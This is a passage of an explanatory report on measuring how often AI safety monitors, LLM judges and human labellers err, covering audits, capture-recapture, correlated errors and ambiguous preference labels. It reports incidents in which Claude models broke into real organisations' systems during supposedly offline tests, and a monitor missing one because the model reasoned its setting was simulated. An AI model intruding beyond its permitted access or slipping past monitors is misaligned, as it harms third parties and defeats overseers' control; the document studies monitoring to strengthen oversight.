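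A single figure for S also may not show which kinds of harm a monitor misses. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) aims to control errors within each true type when AI labels cell types, because some types are rare but clinically important. For monitors, this would mean estimating S separately for sabotage, data theft and other harms, and the sample would need to be large enough to include some of each.

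### Preference labels shown in random order

Labellers who compare two responses need no audit to find S, because showing the responses in random order makes it 50%. If picking the left-hand response counts as the flag, the identity P − S = FP − FN becomes

FP − FN = P − 50%

Here FP is the share of pairs in which the labeller wrongly picks the left-hand response, and FN is the share in which she wrongly picks the right-hand one. If she picks the left-hand response 56% of the time, FP is six percentage points higher than FN. This difference is her position bias, and her choices alone are enough to measure it. With 500 pairs the standard error is 2.2 points, so a six-point bias would be hard to attribute to chance.

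The calculation gives the gap between the two errors but not their sum, and the sum is what the developer most wants to know. Two very different labellers can have the same bias:

| | Careful labeller | Labeller who ignores the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the left-hand response | 56% | 56% |
| Wrongly picks left | 8% | 28% |
| Wrongly picks right | 2% | 22% |
| Total error | 10% | 50% |

Showing the same pair again later, in the opposite order, would distinguish these two labellers. If a labeller picks the left-hand response both times, one of the choices must be wrong. If the labellers don't remember the pairs and their errors are independent, the careful labeller would contradict herself on about 19% of pairs and the other on about 51%. Each labeller's error rate is at least half of her figure. This method has the same weakness as other forms of repeated labelling. Someone who always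 prefers the more flattering answer will choose the same response in both orders and may often be wrong.

### Which misses come to light

The second row of the table needs a record of misses, which software development can supply. Suppose several AI reviewers share a queue of proposed code changes, and a flag means rejecting a change. The misses are accepted changes that later fail in use. If, of the changes they each review, one reviewer rejects 12% and accepts 5% that later fail, while a second rejects 8% and accepts 7% that later fail, the first has two percentage points more correct rejections and two points more wrong ones. A reviewer that also suggests improvements would distort this comparison, just as a Michigan investigator whose referrals prevent maltreatment would.

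Failures are less informative about preference labels. If the code a labeller chose fails, her choice may still have been correct, because the rejected response, which nobody runs, could have been worse.

Incidents that outsiders discover are the obvious place to look for monitors' misses. Several came to light in the summer of 2026, but the developers' accounts describe no case in which a monitor read an AI agent's transcript at the time and did not flag it.

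Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The tests ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, so there were no monitor decisions to score. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which it began doing two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and doubts that the company's own systems would ever have caught any of the three.

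Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had left out. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model was again running without cyber safeguards.

OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads such as these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The June 27 alert was correct, but people decided not to act on it. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic's blocking filters were off for eleven months on contractors' chats. These are gaps in coverage and review, and counting them as a monitor's misses would penalise it for traffic it never read.

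Both companies have since tested monitors on the known incidents. OpenAI believes its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic found that one set of classifiers would have blocked all three of the main incidents and another would have blocked two. It also ran a much wider scan of 481 million transcripts, which found all four of its incidents again. This is limited evidence that the scan catches most such incidents, because a scan that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan.

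OpenAI notes that when it reruns a situation in which a model misbehaved, the model doesn't always misbehave again. If the monitor flags nothing during a rerun, there may have been nothing to flag, so somebody has to check what the model did before counting the result for or against the monitor.

### When the cases are not comparable

Developers often have good reasons not to assign work at random. For example, they send Portuguese conversations to people who read Portuguese and chemistry questions to chemists. Any resulting difference in S directly biases the estimates, as it would in Michigan. Routing one more harmful transcript per hundred to A than to B is enough to produce A's apparent advantage in misses when there is no real one.

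The simplest solution is again to compare only people who share a queue, but that rules out comparing Portuguese readers with Hindi readers unless language changes everyone's error rates by the same amount. Bilingual labellers could help test that assumption. Alternatively, the developer can route most of the work as usual and assign a random 5% by lottery among everyone qualified to do it.

Splitting the data into many small groups by language, subject and week can also bias estimates. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for judge-assignment designs, recommends an estimator that stays unbiased even with many decision-makers or control variables. This estimator could show whether pausing an AI agent changes what it does later, but would not by itself give error rates.

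Developers can check for routing more thoroughly than economists can, because developers have the whole text that the monitor receives, whereas a radiologist sees details in an X-ray that never enter the patient's record. A third monitor could score every transcript before assignment. If it would flag 9% of A's 10,000 transcripts and 7% of B's, the two-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that there was no routing, since the third monitor may miss the kind of harm that differs between the two groups.

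No check can fix the problem if labellers write their own prompts, as many of Anthropic's contractors could. A labeller who asks simple arithmetic questions will get pairs in which the better response is obvious, while one who asks for poems will face harder choices, even though random order still makes S 50% for both. The developer would have to give each pair to a randomly chosen labeller who didn't write the prompt.

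Monitors that can pause a session, like OpenAI's, cause a different problem because they change the traffic they later read. For example, suppose monitors A and B each watch 1,000 sessions, 50 of which would each involve four harmful actions if nobody stopped them. A stops 30 of these at the first harmful action, and B stops 20.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Actual gap in misses | Gap from the formula |
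|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions missed | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful actions that took place | 110 | 140 | | |
| Harmful actions missed | 80 | 120 | 40 | 10 |

The formula works when we count sessions but is badly wrong when we count actions, because A has prevented 30 harmful actions that B had to deal with. Counting each session once solves this, as long as the monitors intervene only after a harmful action. But if a monitor pauses a session before the agent would have done damage, the reviewer sees a harmless transcript and records a false alarm.

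Pauses are likely to become more common. OpenAI now expects staff to halt the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. To keep flags from affecting the comparison, a developer could run monitors on finished transcripts, but this isn't an option when the live monitor is the only protection.

A flag may also change how someone behaves in later sessions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that automated moderation made users more compliant. If each user has a permanent monitor and monitor A's users become more compliant, A will have fewer violations to find afterwards. Randomly assigning a monitor to each session instead spreads this effect over both monitors.

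Traffic changes over time even without interventions. Suppose 5% of transcripts are harmful in June and 3% in July, after the developer releases a better-behaved agent. Two identical monitors each catch 60% of harmful transcripts, but one runs in June and the other in July. The first would have 3% of all transcripts confirmed as harmful, and the second 1.8%. Monitors therefore have to run at the same time to be compared, and an updated monitor's results have to be recorded separately from those of the earlier version.

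### How many cases a comparison needs

Small caseloads produce unreliable rankings even when assignment is perfectly random. These are the standard errors for monitors A and B, in percentage points:

| Cases per monitor | 3-point gap in wrong flags, if misses surface | 3-point gap in wrong flags, if people review flags | 1-point gap in misses, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
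| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With 500 cases each, A's advantage in misses is no larger than its standard error, so the developer would have little idea which monitor misses fewer cases. With 5,000 cases each, the advantage is about three times its standard error. Wrong flags can be measured more precisely by reviewing the flags, because people then count the wrong ones directly. When only the misses are visible, any chance difference in S between the two caseloads appears in the formula's result as a difference in wrong flags.

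Comparing monitors on rare harms requires much larger caseloads. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful and the monitors had the same true-positive rates of 60% and 40%, each would have to read 100,000 transcripts for the gap in misses to be twice its standard error. Together they would make about 100 correct flags, and the precision of the estimated gap depends almost entirely on that number.

Software can read that much, but people can't. The investigators in Baron and colleagues' study averaged about 355 cases each. With that many cases, a 3-point gap in wrong flags like the one between A and B would have a standard error of 2.3 points. The people in *Whose Judgments Count?* averaged only 31 ratings. About 15% of all the ratings favoured removing the comment, and at that rate a person's measured removal rate would typically be off by 6.5 points.

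Shrinkage, which the Michigan researchers also used, reduces the effect of luck by moving each estimate towards the group's average, and moving it further when the caseload is small. The fraction of the distance from the average that remains is

weight = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

Suppose 50 labellers with 500 items each wrongly flag 6% on average, and their measured rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. Chance alone produces a variance of 6 × 94 / 500 = 1.1, so the true variance is about 2.9 and the weight on a labeller's own measured rate is 2.9 / 4 = 0.72. A labeller with a measured rate of 10% gets an estimate of 6 + 0.72 × 4 = 8.9%. For a newcomer with the same measured rate but only 100 items, the chance variance is 5.6, the weight falls to 0.34 and the estimate is 7.3%.

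The shrunken figures are closer to the truth on average, but they can be unfair to particular groups. If newcomers make more mistakes, pulling their figures towards the average for experienced staff hides this, so newcomers should have their own average. Shrinkage also doesn't correct for routing, so a specialist who always gets the hardest cases will look bad however many she handles.

### Letting every monitor read the same transcripts

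Random assignment suits human labellers because paying several people to read every case is expensive. Software monitors can often all read the same transcripts, so the developer doesn't need random assignment to make S equal. Using the same transcripts also makes the comparison more precise. If A and B read the same 1,000 transcripts and erred independently, the gap in misses would have a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 if each read a different 1,000. Dividing the traffic between monitors still makes sense when a monitor is expensive to run or intervenes, since two monitors can't both control the same session.

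A developer can also run a new monitor over old transcripts. Reviewers then only have to read the flagged transcripts they haven't already judged. Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly calculate what an algorithm would have decided in each bail case. They can't check the cases in which the judge demanded cash bail, so they can only set limits on how the algorithm compares with the judge. A developer doesn't have this problem, because reviewers can still read the old transcripts.

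When two monitors read the same transcripts, the overlap between their correct flags gives an estimate of how many harmful transcripts both missed. This is the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 of A's flags and 20 of B's, and 12 of these are the same transcripts. B has found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B finds 40% of all harmful transcripts, its 20 must come from a total of

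30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two monitors found 38 different harmful transcripts between them, which leaves about 12 of the estimated 50 that neither found. The developer can also estimate true-positive rates of 60% for A and 40% for B without opening any transcript that neither monitor flagged. With numbers this small, the estimated total of 50 has a standard error of about 7.

Two monitors are enough here because reviewers have separated the right flags from the wrong ones. The calculation based on agreement had no reviewers, so it needed three. The two monitors still need to be independent, but only on the harmful transcripts. If both are good at spotting the same obvious cases, they might have 16 finds in common instead of 12. The estimated total would then be 37.5, and since they would have found 34 between them, the developer would conclude that they had missed only three or four harmful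 transcripts when they had actually missed 16.

Capture-recapture takes less work than the shared audit but can't detect harm that both monitors miss. The shared audit can, because its readers open transcripts that every monitor passed. When Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the three main incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might have made the same mistake, in which case the estimated total would have left out that incident.

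## Whether labellers and models make the same mistakes

When two monitors make the same mistakes, the shared mistakes distort capture-recapture estimates. They also distort the results of Dawid and Skene's algorithm and the three-monitor formulas, which treat agreement beyond chance as evidence of the truth and so count shared mistakes as signs of accuracy. The reliability of all these methods depends on how often monitors make the same mistakes.

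### What a little shared error does

The three monitors in the earlier example all read the same 10,000 transcripts, 10% of them harmful. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 keep their individual error rates but now tend to err on the same transcripts. Among both harmful and harmless transcripts, the share flagged by both monitors is two percentage points higher than it would be if they erred independently, which is a covariance of 0.02 given the truth. The number of harmful transcripts they both miss rises from 60 to 80, and the number of harmless ones they both flag rises from 45 to 225.

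The developer sees only that monitors 1 and 2 both flag 805 transcripts instead of 605. Their overall covariance rises from 0.04095 to 0.06095, while the other two covariances and T stay the same. The formulas then give these estimates:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (S) | 10% | 13.1% |
| Monitor 1, true-positive rate | 80% | 83.0% |
| Monitor 1, false-positive rate | 10% | 7.0% |
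| Monitor 2, true-positive rate | 70% | 72.7% |
| Monitor 2, false-positive rate | 5% | 2.3% |
| Monitor 3, true-positive rate | 60% | 44.5% |
| Monitor 3, false-positive rate | 2% | 2.3% |

Because monitors 1 and 2 share mistakes, the formulas make them look better on both kinds of error and make monitor 3, which doesn't share those mistakes, look much worse. The 1,311 transcripts that the formulas count as harmful behave like a mixture of 961 harmful ones and 350 harmless ones that monitors 1 and 2 tend to flag together. Monitor 3 flags 60% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, or 44.5% of the mixture. A developer who kept the two highest-scoring monitors would drop the only independent one.

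The shared error in this example is modest, with a correlation of 0.11 between the two monitors' errors on harmful transcripts and 0.31 on harmless ones. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas of this kind for three medical tests and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption fails.

### Why the counts may not reveal it

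With three monitors, estimating the error rates uses all the counts, leaving none to test the independence assumption. The wrong estimates in the table reproduce all eight counts exactly. Adding a term for shared errors creates more unknowns than the counts can determine, so many solutions fit. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) encountered this problem in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* with medical and veterinary tests that rely on the same biological principle.

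A fourth monitor makes a check possible. If all four err independently, every covariance equals S(1 − S) J_j J_k, and therefore

Cov(1,2) × Cov(3,4) = Cov(1,3) × Cov(2,4) = Cov(1,4) × Cov(2,3)

Suppose the fourth monitor has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 4%, and shares no errors with the others. The first product is 0.00146 and the other two are 0.00098, so the developer knows that some monitors share errors. But the first product would also be too large if monitors 3 and 4 shared errors. Both explanations fit all 16 counts exactly. The correct one gives an S of 10%, while the other gives the same wrong figures as before, with S at 13.1% and monitor 3's true-positive rate at 44.5%.

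A fifth independent monitor would answer the question if only one pair could share errors. If three monitors could share errors, the developer would again be unable to answer it, because a model in which monitors 3, 4 and 5 share errors also fits the data exactly.

According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) showed that estimated error rates for medical tests depend on what the model assumes about how tests share errors, yet researchers can rarely tell competing models apart. In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases removes most of this dependence on the model's assumptions.

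Monitors 1 and 2 both flag about 328 transcripts that monitors 3 and 4 both pass. Of these transcripts, 35% are harmful if monitors 1 and 2 share errors, and 96% are if monitors 3 and 4 do. Reading 20 of them would almost certainly be enough to show which pair shares errors.

Checking a single judge's consistency doesn't reveal repeated errors either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a Claude model mark 180 answers against checklists and calculated a standard measure of consistency. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.470. The judge's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which made its verdicts look more consistent.

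### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

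Some of this agreement may be due to the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that unrelated models will also give the same wrong answer if one wrong option is especially tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Tempting wrong options harm the overlap methods as much as shared training does, because the raters agree on a wrong answer either way.

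Two monitors that are both wrong about a flag have necessarily given the same answer, so for yes-or-no decisions the useful figure is how often they are wrong on the same case. Two studies from 2026 measured this as a correlation between errors and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

where k is the actual number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The truth was the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. They compared small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with frontier models, the most capable ones available.

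| Study | Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same nine | Choosing the better response | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | Choosing the better response | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 1.4 |

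All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's algorithm got 70.7% of these labels right and majority vote got 72.0%, but the algorithm did slightly better on another set.

The three frontier judges in the last row were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two such judges with error rates of 8% would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The agreement formula for preference labels would then estimate each judge's accuracy at 96.6% instead of 92%, which leaves out more than half of the judge's errors.

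Using models from different companies does little to reduce correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The two most correlated models in Kohli's study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Difficulty doesn't explain much of the correlation either. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair, the correlation among frontier judges hardly changed. They could not identify the cause.

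*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A developer who switches to more capable monitors may therefore get fewer errors but a less reliable estimate of how many remain.

### When the reference labels are wrong too

Checking a rater against reference labels avoids assuming that raters err independently of each other, but reference labels contain errors of their own. For a yes-or-no decision, the rater and the reference disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, write this as

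measured error = rater's error + reference's error − 2 × share of cases on which both are wrong

The measured error is too low whenever the rater shares more than half of the reference's errors. Suppose the rater is wrong on 10% of cases and the reference on 6%:

| Both wrong | Measured error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 0.6% (independent errors) | 14.8% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 6% | 4% |

Shared errors can also make a less accurate rater appear more accurate. For example, suppose there are two possible labels and the reference is wrong on 6% of cases. If one rater is wrong on 10% of cases, and both it and the reference are wrong on 4%, the rater's measured error is 8%. If a better rater is wrong on 8% of cases, but both it and the reference are wrong on only 1%, its measured error is 12%.

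When developers use one model's answers to grade another's, the two models may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because the judge and the weaker model had often made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

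Goel and colleagues tested whether this favouritism extends beyond a judge's own family. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in two forms, multiple-choice and open-ended. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's. Nine judges then marked the open-ended answers without an answer key. Among models of equal accuracy, every judge tended to give higher marks to those whose mistakes were more like its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

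Chen and Le came across the problem while testing systems that decide whether a user's new remark makes a stored fact about that user out of date. Their reference was the majority vote of three AI annotators, two of which were Claude models. On 27 uncertain cases, they compared the reference and another Claude-based system with a human annotator's labels. If the human was right, the system was wrong on 10 cases, the reference on 11, and both on 7. Scoring the system against the reference therefore gave 10 + 11 − 14 = 7 errors, three fewer than it made.

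### Human labellers

There is much less evidence on people. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same item are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models on the same three datasets. People therefore seem to share fewer errors than models do. However, Kohli treated the same people's majority view as the truth, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. He also drew the ten labels from each item's label totals, without tracking who gave them, so the estimate leaves out errors that particular people tend to share across many items.

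No study seems to have measured how much labellers' errors coincide because they share instructions, training or AI assistance. The effect could be large. Suppose a bad rule in the instructions makes every labeller choose the wrong response in 5% of pairs, and each labeller independently errs on 10% of the rest. The true error rate is 14.5%, and two labellers will agree on 82.9% of pairs. From that agreement rate, the agreement formula gives an error rate of 9.4%, which leaves out the errors caused by the bad rule. A wrong suggestion from an AI assistant would have the same effect if all the labellers followed it.

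Chen and Le's labels show how hard it can be to tell whether AI assistance has influenced a human labeller. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra first labelled 68 items. The researchers discarded those labels, and one of them then relabelled the items, making the same decision as the agent on 67. On an earlier batch, which this researcher had labelled without seeing any AI labels, the same model had matched only 29 of 41 decisions. The agent's labels may have influenced the researcher, but the later items may also be ones on which people and the model agree anyway, since a second annotator who saw no AI labels matched the agent on all 68. Chen and Le do not treat the researcher's 68 labels as independent human judgments.

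### Ways to reduce or allow for shared errors

The simplest remedy is to choose raters of different kinds. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. That figure makes their errors look more independent than they are, because the error rates are very different, about 11% for frontier judges and 34% for open-weight judges. Even if an open-weight judge were wrong on every pair that a frontier judge got wrong, the correlation would be only about 0.5. At 0.07, the open-weight judge is wrong on about 43% of the frontier judge's errors, compared with 34% of all pairs. The three-rater method also needs a third kind of rater, because the errors of two open-weight judges would have a correlation of about 0.2.

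Even completely different raters can find the same cases hard. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that all the tests for a disease may detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Suppose two unrelated monitors each catch 90% of blatant harm and 30% of subtle harm, and half of the harmful transcripts are blatant. Each monitor catches 60% of the harmful transcripts overall, and 45% are caught by both, rather than the 36% that the independence assumption implies.

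Another approach is to build shared errors into the statistical model. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* recommends doing this for patients who have the disease, even when researchers are unsure whether the tests share errors, because it made the estimates only slightly less precise in simulations. Wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but it was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes a model of this kind for AI judges. Researchers using these models still can't choose between explanations that fit the counts equally well, as in the four-monitor example.

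Alarms for inconsistent scores have similar limits. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that some groups with correlated errors don't trigger his alarm. The safer alarm, which is triggered by an impossible error rate, would not go off for the three monitors here, because all the wrong estimates lie between 0% and 100%.

A developer can instead report a range that allows for some shared error. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5% and the three-judge formulas gave 50.2%. Allowing for the actual amount of shared error gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. But a developer can't work out that amount from the three judges' verdicts and needs another source, such as human checks. In the researchers' simulations, increasing the shared error raised the formulas' average error from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while the error from a random audit of 10% of cases stayed within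 about one point.

Chen and colleagues derive bounds that hold however the models' errors are related, as long as someone has checked how reliable particular patterns of answers are. In the three-monitor example, all three flag about 353 transcripts and none flags about 7,750. If checks establish that at least 95% of the first group are harmful and at least 99% of the second are harmless, S must be between 3.4% and 23.3%, which is a wide range.

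Comparisons based on random assignment avoid the problem because they don't use the overlap between monitors. If the three monitors each read a random third of the traffic, their reviewed flags will show that monitor 1 misses two fewer harmful transcripts per hundred than monitor 3, whether or not monitors 1 and 2 would have made the same mistakes.

The reviewers' errors can still distort the comparison. If they use an AI assistant that shares monitor 1's weaknesses, they might confirm three of monitor 1's nine wrong flags per hundred transcripts and none of monitor 3's. Monitor 1's advantage in misses would then appear to be five points instead of two.

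## Whether a preference label has a correct answer

Every method so far assumes that each case has one correct answer. For a preference label, that may not be true. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn, and a labeller prefers a warm, readable response with a minor mistake to a dry, accurate one. Whether her choice is an error depends on what makes an answer correct:

| What makes an answer correct | She is wrong if | What her error rate measures |
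|---|---|---|
| The judgment of careful experts | Experts would choose the dry response | How often she departs from the experts |
| The written instructions | The instructions put accuracy above tone | How often she fails to follow the instructions |
| Her own preferences | She would choose the dry response on reflection | How often she misreports her own view |
| Nothing, for this pair | Never | Nothing, so the pair should not count |

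These definitions can give different error rates for the same labels. In the earlier example, a bad rule in the instructions misled every labeller on 5% of pairs. Their error rate is 14.5% if experts decide what is correct, but 9.5% if the correct label is the one that follows the instructions, because labels that follow the bad rule then count as correct.

Legal scholars disagree in much the same way about whether court cases have correct answers. As Fischman explains, Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines an answer, H. L. A. Hart held that it usually does, and many legal realists thought that it seldom does. Fischman's method works without settling this dispute, because it shows how much error each view implies.

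### The indeterminacy-error curve

Fischman calls a case indeterminate if the law doesn't require a unique result. His indeterminacy-error curve gives the lowest average error consistent with the decision-makers' flag rates for any assumed share of indeterminate cases.

To apply it to preference labels, let a flag again mean "the longer response is better". Let i be the share of pairs with no unique answer, and q the share in which only the longer response is right. In the remaining pairs, only the shorter one is right. A labeller who makes no errors must flag every pair in q and may flag any number of those in i, so her flag rate lies between q and q + i. If her flag rate is below q, she has missed at least the difference. If it is above q + i, at least the excess must be wrong flags. Therefore

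error_j ≥ max(q − P_j, 0) + max(P_j − q − i, 0)

Because q is unknown, for each value of i we average this minimum over all labellers, weighted by caseload, and find the q that makes the average smallest. That smallest average is the height of the curve at i. Combinations of i and error below the curve are impossible, and those on or above it fit the data, up to a ceiling on error that rarely matters.

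Suppose two labellers get equal random shares of the same pairs and flag 70% and 50%. If every pair has one right answer, q could be 60%. The first labeller then has at least 10% wrong flags and the second at least 10% misses, for an average of 10%, and no other q gives less. If 10% of pairs have no unique answer, q could be 55%, and a labeller who makes no errors could flag anything from 55% to 65%. Each labeller is now five points outside the range, so the minimum falls to 5%. In general it is (20% − i) / 2, until it reaches zero:

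| Pairs with no unique answer (i) | Minimum average error, as a share of all pairs | Minimum average error among pairs with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 20% or more | 0% | 0% |

The minimum error rate always reaches zero when i, the share of cases with no right answer, equals the gap between the highest and lowest flag rates. For Fischman's seven imaginary judges, whose flag rates run from 10% to 60%, the minimum is 12.9% if every case has a right answer, 5.7% if 20% of cases have none, and zero if 50% have none.

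In the New York asylum data, judges decided at least 20% of claims wrongly if every claim has a right answer, and at least 10% if a fifth of claims have none. That 10% of all claims is 12.5% of the claims that do have a right answer. The judges could all be free of error only if at least 84% of claims had no right answer. Someone who thinks the judges rarely err must therefore accept that the law doesn't settle most of these claims. The data don't show how many claims have no right answer, or how far, if at all, the true error rate exceeds the minimum.

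Real labellers can differ almost as much as the two in the example. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied aesthetic judgments and found that the share of comparisons in which a labeller chose option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. If the two most extreme labellers judged the same mix of pairs, either they were wrong on at least 8.6% of pairs on average, or at least 17.2% of pairs had no unique answer, or there was some of each. The share of comparisons that a labeller called a tie ranged from 0% to 25.7%, so labellers also disagreed about how often one option was better.

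### How often labellers agree

In *TaP* (2025), people compared two responses to each of 300 prompts and chose a winner or a tie. They agreed with one another close to 80% of the time, above the range of 60% to 75% that the paper gives for comparison. Language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but some of that agreement may have come from shared mistakes.

How often labellers agree depends heavily on the question. In *PairPref* (2026), two people judged whether a user's stated preference applied to a particular situation, and they agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three labellers followed a set procedure for comparing two items. All three gave the same label in 70 of 100 comparisons, and each gave a different label in five. The paper concludes that the task is objectively decidable and not a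 matter of taste. But a procedure can produce agreement by telling people what to look for. For example, labellers told to choose the longer response would agree almost perfectly, regardless of which response was better.

Some published datasets show even more agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public collection of preference labels. It compared a labeller's vote with those of the pair's other labellers whenever the others all preferred the same response. The vote matched 96% of the time when the others' preference was slight, and in all 3,929 cases when it was stronger. These figures leave out votes on pairs where the other labellers were split, so they are not an overall agreement rate. The lack of any dissent from the stronger preferences is surprising for independent judgments, so the published labels may be only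 a selection of those collected.

A developer can give "error" a clear meaning by choosing whose reading of the instructions counts as correct. *Play Favorites* (2025) used raters trained on written guidelines, and all three raters of an item agreed 81% of the time. A separate team with more expertise in the guidelines labelled 210 of the items, and the researchers measured the raters' accuracy against that team's labels.

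### Asking the same person twice

If labellers disagree only because they hold different views, each should give the same label when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a task where the labeller's own preference is the only standard. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%.

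If slips are independent and equally common on both occasions, this means each choice departs from the person's settled preference about 20% of the time. The figure is rough, because there were only ten people and a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Choices were more stable when people had first called one response "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%), though the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their later tests because of this difference.

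Repeat labels can also show how much disagreement is due to slips and how much to differences of view. Let a be the rate at which people agree with themselves, b the rate at which two people agree with each other, and d the share of pairs on which their settled preferences differ. Where their preferences match, two people agree at rate a. Where their preferences differ, they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens at rate 1 − a. Therefore

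b = (1 − d) × a + d × (1 − a)

d = (a − b) / (2a − 1)

For example, if people agree with themselves on 82% of pairs and with each other on 73%, each person slips on 10% of pairs, and two people truly differ on about 14%. If the two agreement rates were equal, slips alone would explain the disagreement. But people who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, and a mistake that someone makes every time will be counted as their real preference.

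In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But different people's ratings of the same pair were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons, which suggests lasting differences in how people judged similarity.

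Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 offered no plausible basis for a preference, and that in 14 the person had formed a view on the spot about something open to several readings. These shares don't apply to labels in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also relied on their own reading of the content.

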